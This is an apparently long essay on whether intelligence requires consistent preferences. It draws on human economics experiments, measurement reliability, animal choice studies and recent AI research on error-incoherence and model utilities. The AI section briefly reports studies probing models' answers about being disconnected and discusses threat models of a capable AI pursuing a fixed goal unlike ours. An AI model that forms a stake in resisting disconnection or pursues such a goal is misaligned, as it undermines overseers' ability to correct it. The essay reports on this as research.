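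An action error can lose a player many points. If both players follow the plan above and one of them defects by mistake, she gets 50 points instead of 48 in that round. In the next round she cooperates again, but her partner now defects, so she gets only 12. From then on both defect and get 25 each per round. Over the ten rounds after her mistake she gets 237 points instead of 480, a loss of 243 compared with the 2 extra points she got by defecting. Her partner loses points too, so people in the less consistent groups suffered from one another's mistakes as well as their own. An inconsistent person who played with consistent partners might have earned more than this experiment suggests.

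The economists interpret consistency as the discipline to do what one has decided. In support, they cite an experiment in which Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of choice they wanted to follow. People often broke the rules they had endorsed. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in only 13 percent. On this interpretation, many inconsistent choices are slips by people who have a goal and would correct themselves if they noticed. Avoiding such slips takes care, and how careful people are need not depend on how clever they are.

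### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

All these comparisons depend on how well researchers can measure one person's consistency. If a thermometer gave a different reading each time, we couldn't use it to find out whether people with a high temperature sleep badly. Psychologists call a measure reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time they take the test. At a reliability of 1, all the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, while at 0.5, half of it comes from error.

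*On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) calculated the reliability of two indices of consistency, including the CCEI, in eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. In the paper's own experiments, participants repeatedly divided money between themselves and their best friend. When people did the same task twice, the reliability of the CCEI was between 0.28 and 0.63. For 97 people who returned after about five months, it was 0.51. By the usual standards, anything below 0.5 is poor and a good measure needs at least 0.75.

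The Dutch participants took the test only once, so Nitsch and colleagues compared one half of each person's decisions with the other half and found a reliability of 0.50. The full test has twice as many decisions, so it should be somewhat more reliable. A standard formula for doubling the length of a test gives about 0.67, but this is only a rough estimate because the CCEI isn't a simple total.

Unreliable scores make correlations smaller than they would otherwise be. Random errors in one test are unrelated to errors in the other, so they add nothing to the tendency of the scores to rise together. But they do spread the scores out, and a correlation is that shared tendency divided by the spread of both scores. This gives a formula:

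observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Willadsen and colleagues report that a short version of Raven's matrices has a reliability of 0.76. If the true correlation between intelligence and consistency is 0.5, and the consistency test has a reliability of 0.50, we should expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.50 × 0.76), or 0.31. The table gives the expected correlations for other values.

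| True correlation | Observed if reliability of consistency is 0.28 | Observed if it is 0.50 | Observed if it is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

So even if the most intelligent people were always the most consistent, a researcher using the middle figure would find a correlation of only 0.62. Smaller correlations are harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs about 85 people. If unreliable tests reduce it to 0.18, she needs about 230. Harbaugh and colleagues had mathematics scores for 37 children, so their failure to find a significant link is very weak evidence that there is none.

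The correlation between two tests of ability evidently depends on what they contain as well as on how reliable they are. Willadsen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between their two tests in adults, and correcting for the tests' reliabilities of about 0.76 and 0.81 raises it only to 0.38. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports an uncorrected correlation of 0.62 between a longer reflection test and a broader intelligence test.

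Errors can also make a correlation too large. If someone takes both tests in the same hour and is bored or has a headache, both scores may be lower. The scores will then rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to lasting ability. The formula is valid only if this doesn't happen.

### Why the scores are unreliable

Nitsch and colleagues think reliability is low mainly because most people are about equally consistent. Similarly, if we used an ordinary tape measure on ten people whose heights were within a centimetre of one another, we would rank them in a different order each time, though each measurement would be nearly right. To test whether careless choices were the cause, the researchers let participants revise some of their earlier decisions, but neither consistency nor reliability improved.

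In their data, a person's first score was a surprisingly poor guide to the second. Assuming that everyone was average would have given better predictions. Where people barely differ in consistency, even a perfect correlation with intelligence would mean that the most intelligent people are only slightly more consistent than the rest.

The Dutch sample probably had larger real differences, since it included people of all ages and levels of education. But people's consistency may also depend on what they are choosing. Chen and colleagues had two years of records of what their 1,055 customers spent on meat and vegetables. The average CCEI was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

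Unreliable scores could explain part of this. Chen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 between customers' supermarket scores in different years. If we take 0.15 as the reliability of those scores and 0.5 as that of the experiment, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.05, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,055 people. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.14, which Chen and colleagues would probably have detected. So the two kinds of consistency may be related, but they are unlikely to be the same trait.

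Ordinary changes in taste also affected the supermarket scores, since customers wanted different food in spring than in autumn and bought differently at mealtimes and during sales. Those who shopped more often were more consistent, by about 0.024 on the CCEI for every ten extra shopping days a month. Their Raven scores made no difference. In the laboratory, a second group of 302 customers made decisions about gambles, sharing money, and ham and tomatoes. Their scores on the three tasks correlated at between 0.25 and 0.41. If each task had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlations would be between about 0.5 and 0.8. People may therefore have a general skill at experiments of this kind that they don't need when they shop for food.

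This makes the relationship with wealth in the Dutch data harder to explain. If the experiment measures an ability that applies in many areas of life, we would expect it to have some effect on supermarket purchases. The ability might apply mainly to unfamiliar financial decisions, such as choosing a pension, which are more like dividing points between accounts than grocery shopping is.

### What a correlation could show

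Suppose better tests established a true correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and consistency. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 40 percent of the more intelligent half of the population would still be in the less consistent half. The share would be about 32 percent with a correlation of 0.54, which Burgoyne and colleagues found for puzzles, and about 20 percent with a correlation of 0.8. These people would be counterexamples to the claim that someone has to be more consistent than average to be more intelligent than average.

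Foster's objection depends on a stronger claim, that an agent must be consistent to have any intelligence at all. A correlation can't establish this, however large it is. Taller people tend to be heavier, but a tall, thin man is still tall. A level of consistency below which nobody can solve problems or carry out plans would support the objection, but none of these studies found one. A third of the university students in the snack experiment violated GARP at least once, and they were evidently intelligent enough to get into university.

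Finding no correlation wouldn't settle the question either. A low correlation with Raven's matrices would fit Stanovich's view that intelligence and rationality differ. But someone who defines intelligence as instrumental competence could reply that matrices are the wrong test, and that household wealth and earnings in the repeated game are better evidence, at least among people who want money. Consistent people did better on both. This supports the claim that inconsistency makes people somewhat worse at reaching some of their goals. It also fits Yudkowsky's measure, on which inconsistency can lower a score without reducing it to zero.

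Even if people become more consistent as they become more intelligent, their remaining inconsistencies are not a reason to deny that they are intelligent. If the trend continued until a perfectly intelligent agent had no inconsistent preferences, it would show only that an agent more intelligent than us is possible. The trend may not continue that far. In the snack experiment it had nearly levelled off by the age of eleven, and Caliari's more sophisticated participants looked less consistent than those who followed simple rules.

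## Animals and AI systems

If intelligence required consistent preferences, we would expect people to be more consistent than pigeons, and large AI models to be more consistent than small ones. But Keith Stanovich, who separates rationality from IQ, argued in a 2013 article that humans are sometimes less rational than other animals, in the economist's sense of obeying the axioms of rational choice.

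### Why people might choose less consistently than animals

Some animals choose consistently on tests like the ones economists use for shoppers. In experiments by the economist John Kagel and colleagues, rats could press levers a limited number of times to get two drinks, root beer and a cocktail mixer. The experimenters made one drink require more presses but gave the rats enough extra presses to get the same amounts of both drinks as before. The rats then drank more of the other drink, as a consistent shopper would.

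In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão describes another finding that impressed Stanovich. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers because they find them unfair. When Keith Jensen and colleagues devised a version for chimpanzees, the proposers almost always made selfish offers, and the responders accepted almost anything above zero.

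The chimpanzees behaved more like the self-interested agents of economics textbooks, but that doesn't make them more consistent than people. A woman who refuses $1 out of $10 may find accepting an insulting offer worse than both players getting nothing. She can hold that preference every time and rank all the outcomes without contradicting herself. Her refusal is irrational only if we assume that money is all she cares about.

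Stanovich argues that an animal with a simpler mind can follow the axioms more easily. One reason is that people respond to more features of a situation. Sen's dinner guest won't take the last apple, whereas a pigeon will eat a grain of corn whether or not it is the last in the dish. To an observer who recorded only what was on offer and what each of them took, the guest would seem inconsistent but the pigeon would not.

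People also care about what things and actions stand for. A widow might refuse $2,000 for her wedding ring but never consider paying $500 for an identical ring in a shop. She seems to put two prices on the same object, but only one of the rings reminds her of her husband.

Stanovich's remaining reason is that people evaluate their own desires. John prefers smoking to not smoking, but he wishes he preferred not smoking. These preferences don't contradict each other, because one is about smoking and the other is about which preference to have. But together they can lead him to act inconsistently, such as by buying a packet of cigarettes in the evening and throwing it away in the morning. An animal that doesn't evaluate its desires can't have this kind of conflict.

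A reader commenting on lukeprog's *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals* (2012) suggested that all three causes are forms of rationality at which humans are unusually good. This seems right, because it takes intelligence to notice that an apple is the last one, or to ask whether a desire is worth having. Some evidence suggests that refusing unfair offers also takes mental work. When Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of people's right frontal lobes in 2006, those people accepted more unfair offers.

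### Whether animals really are more consistent

Zilhão disputes Stanovich's claim that animals have consistent preferences and people don't. Stanovich infers from this difference that people's more complex minds make them inconsistent, which assumes that natural selection would make any animal consistent if complexity didn't get in the way. Using Kacelnik's distinction, Zilhão replies that biological rationality (maximising reproductive success) doesn't reliably produce economic rationality (having consistent preferences). An animal that always maximised its reproductive success would be consistent, because it would always be maximising the same thing. But no animal does this in all circumstances, and biologists have found inconsistent preferences in several species.

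Thomas Waite (2001) studied grey jays, North American birds that store food for the winter. He put raisins at different depths in a tube, and a bird took a greater risk the further in it went.

| Option | Raisins | Distance into the tube |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 28 cm |
| B | 2 | 42 cm |
| C | 3 | 56 cm |

The jays preferred A to B and B to C, so by transitivity they should have preferred A to C, but they didn't. Their preferences resemble those of the professor choosing among three university posts. The jays wouldn't go 14 cm deeper for one more raisin, but they seem to have been willing to go about 28 cm deeper for two more.

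Sharoni Shafir (1994) found intransitive preferences in honeybees choosing between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. He took the intransitivity as evidence that bees compare flowers with one another rather than giving each one a fixed value.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It moves towards food and away from light, so Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its preferences were transitive. But adding a third option changed its preference between the other two, which wouldn't happen if each option had a fixed value.

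The slime mould's choices were transitive and the jays' were not, although jays can remember where they hid large amounts of food. This shows that an organism needs very little intelligence to have transitive preferences. It doesn't show that brains make animals less consistent, because the experiments were separate and offered different options.

Some of animals' inconsistency may come from changes in hunger. In experiments with starlings, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik found that adding a poor option changed the birds' choices between better ones only when it also changed how well fed they were. Zilhão accepts that we can often make an animal's choices count as consistent by redescribing its options or aims, but if we did this every time, any choices would count as consistent, as they would for people. He concludes that people and animals are not very different in this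 respect.

That conclusion is too strong. Zilhão's examples refute the claim that animals are always consistent, but they don't show whether animals and people are inconsistent equally often. We can't find out by comparing jays choosing raisins with students choosing gambles either, because the result depends so much on the options offered. Stanovich could still be right that symbols, context and second thoughts give people additional ways to be inconsistent.

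### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which says that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent machine would relentlessly pursue one mistaken goal. He pointed out that humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, don't pursue a single goal that way.

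Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking acquaintances for their opinions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the design. One person listed AI models, another listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known people, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the people who made the lists also ranked by intelligence, so there were 14 volunteers in all.

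Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his theory, and he shuffled the entries before each person ranked them. He asked those judging intelligence to consider what an entity was capable of, not how well it used its abilities. He asked those judging coherence how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

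Living creatures that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence, and the same was true of institutions and of AI models. When an AI model and a living creature ranked about equally on intelligence, the volunteers ranked the AI model much lower on coherence.

This is evidence about what a few people believe. The volunteers all had or were working towards doctorates, had done research in neuroscience or machine learning, and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that intelligent agents may seem incoherent only because we can't follow their reasons. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of what it does.

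The three questions about coherence also differ from one another. LessWrong readers discussed this in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post that criticises the 2026 paper. One noted that a thermostat's behaviour fits a single goal better than Google's does, but this may only mean that Google has more goals, and more complicated ones. Someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same resolution is incoherent in a different way, because she defeats her own efforts. An agent could have very complicated values without ever defeating its own efforts.

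Another reader in the same discussion thought that people really do become less coherent as they learn, because they gain abilities that don't work together as well as their earlier ones did. Nearly everything a baby does helps it get food or sleep. As an adult, the same person may take up acrobatics without connecting it to the rest of their life, or learn to solve the exercises in a mathematics textbook without seeing how the theorems relate.

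### How a less coherent agent can achieve more

Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently:

effectiveness ≈ capability × share applied coherently

Some invented numbers show what follows from this.

| Agent | Capability | Share applied coherently | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 9 |
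| B | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| C | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

Agent B is less than half as coherent as A but achieves more than four times as much. A tenfold rise in capability increases effectiveness unless the coherent share falls to a tenth or less of what it was. Between C and D, the share falls to less than a tenth, so D achieves less than C despite being ten times as capable.

The formula also explains why an intelligent agent might leave some of its inconsistencies alone. One LessWrong reader pointed out that becoming more coherent takes effort the agent could spend on its goals instead. Suppose B uses 10 of its 100 units of capability to sort out its conflicting aims. If this raises the coherent share of the remaining 90 units from 40 to 50 percent, B's effectiveness rises from 40 to 45. But if the share rises only to 42 percent, its effectiveness falls to 37.8. Similarly,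 a surgeon with circular preferences among holidays has little reason to spend a weekend making them consistent.

Nobody has units for capability or coherence, so the formula is only a way of thinking about how they relate. It also treats the two as separate, which they may not be. Another reader argued that solving a new problem often means combining many smaller solutions, which an agent can't do if it loses track of its aim halfway through. If so, the intelligence needed for long projects already includes some coherence. That is a good reason to expect capable agents to keep to a plan while they carry it out, but they could still have circular preferences about other things.

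### How AI models' mistakes vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* replaces the volunteers' opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and asked whether a model that failed did so in the same way each time. They divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

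Suppose a model writes a program ten times, and seven of the ten versions pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of perfect. Bias² is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the total error is 0.30 and the error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 70 percent.

With a single test like this, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model can become more error-incoherent just by getting better. If it goes from never passing to passing nine times out of ten, its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 90 percent. With many tests, error-incoherence also depends on whether the model keeps failing the same ones.

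Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering general knowledge and graduate-level science questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in safety-related situations, such as someone wanting to disconnect it. On all of these tasks, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

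Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at each science question and each software repair with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as successful but had much higher error-incoherence. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A wrong answer may need a longer argument to seem plausible, so a question with several tempting wrong answers could produce long and varied attempts from any model.

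The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose unevenly on the hardest ones. The Gemma 3 family had a similar pattern. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

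Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface by moving downhill one step at a time. The models then had to find the lowest point on their own, in 2,048 steps. Larger models ended closer to that point. Increasing a model's size reduced its bias much faster than its variance, so scatter made up a larger share of the remaining error. The team concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over a long sequence.

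Averaging several answers makes models more reliable. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.21, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.021 and the error-incoherence from 70 to 19 percent. But averaging requires repeated attempts, so it can't be used for irreversible actions such as deleting a file.

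### Whether varied mistakes mean inconsistent preferences

Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether an agent's preferences are consistent. A schoolboy who can't remember what seven times eight is might write 54 on Monday, 56 on Tuesday and 58 on Wednesday, even though he wants to get the sum right each time. An AI model with cyclic preferences could give the same wrong answer every time, and its error-incoherence would then be 0.

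Critics on LessWrong made several objections of this kind. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with tiny variance and even less bias. Nearly all of its error would come from variance, so it would count as very incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that randomness is often the best policy. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, has to be unpredictable but still wants to win every round.

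In a reply, the paper's team accepted part of this criticism. They said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because the paper measured only whether a model's errors agree across repeated attempts. They also said that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for advanced AI. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

One commenter defended the measure as indirect evidence about goals. If a very capable agent had a fixed goal that differed from ours, it would usually know the best way to pursue that goal, so it would tend to fail us in the same way each time. Varied failures would be some evidence that it has no such goal. This is reasonable, but it is only evidence against a fixed goal that differs from ours. The agent may still be trying to do what we asked and making mistakes, as the schoolboy is.

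The safety questions come closer to testing preferences, because they are about what a model would choose or accept. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers almost every time. They picked this example because it was one of the most variable in the set. A person who answered like that might have no settled preference, or might be close to indifferent and choose at random.

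### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that larger AI models had more consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times with the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

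They then looked for one set of utilities that would explain each model's answers. In the method they used, an outcome's utility varies around an average, so the model sometimes picks the outcome it usually likes less. If μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance, then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose the parrot's average utility is 1 point higher than a kayak's, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent of the time. The better these predictions fit the model's choices, the closer its preferences are to a single ranking.

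The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. Cycles were much rarer in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. In the largest models, they occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the sets, compared with 25 percent for an agent that tossed a coin for every pair.

This doesn't show that large models are more consistent than people. Tversky designed his gambles to be nearly equal so that cycles would appear. Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that ranged from a gift of a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. A person comparing things that differ so much would probably produce few cycles too.

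Later work also casts doubt on the idea that a model's answers vary randomly around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Every model in the study violated the condition on every set of questions, and the violations were too large to be explained by a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every option. The models may be more like the professor who ranks meeting places differently on each day of the week.

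However, Mazeika and colleagues allowed some outcomes to vary more than others, so even a single ranking can violate the condition. If a model's view of A varies a lot while its views of B and C hardly vary, A may beat C less reliably than B does, even though A has the highest average. The newer result is therefore a problem for simpler methods that assume equal variation, but it doesn't by itself refute *Utility Engineering*.

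*Incoherent Values?* (2026) found inconsistencies that comparisons between separate pairs can miss. It arranged outcomes in ladders and compared each step with something outside the ladder. For example, if a model prefers a gift of $1,000 to one of $100, and $100 to $10, it should choose the gift over a week's holiday more often as the amount rises. Most of the models' answers generally trended in the right direction, but they kept strictly to the order only 59.5 percent of the time on average, and between 10.1 and 80.1 percent for individual models. A consistent agent would be close to 100 percent. The inconsistencies were conflicts with the models' own preferences within the ladder, so they didn't depend on anyone else's view of which step was better.

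### Newer models, and choices with consequences

Much more capable models have since replaced those in *Utility Engineering* and those in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which were among the best available in the summer of 2025. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test of stated preferences on seven later models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. It fitted a single ranking to some of each model's choices, and the ranking correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the others on average. But it also found a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour.

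A language model trained on millions of pages by people who prefer health to illness can produce answers that favour health without acting to bring about any outcome. Its answers would rank outcomes consistently, but by Yudkowsky's definition it would have no optimisation power unless it steered events towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from 10 providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, choices between tasks and made them do what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then had to answer it. In another, it picked one of two pieces of professional work and had to begin it. In a third, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The task could be tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, or creative, such as inventing metaphors.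 The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices, so the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found appeared again when choices had consequences. Position bias may explain part of it. Several models strongly favoured one position on the page, and the researchers put the options in random order. A model that always took the first option would choose at random between any two tasks, and would produce cycles without having cyclic preferences. If weaker models did this more often, they would look less consistent than they are.

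Wang and colleagues also mention two studies with less orderly results. Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared what models say they prefer with what they choose, and found only moderate consistency. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get models to work harder by offering them outcomes they had said they preferred, but found no reliable effect. A person who said she wanted a pay rise but worked no harder to get one might not want it very much, or might doubt that the offer was real. Either explanation could also apply to a model, and a test of its stated preferences can't distinguish between them.
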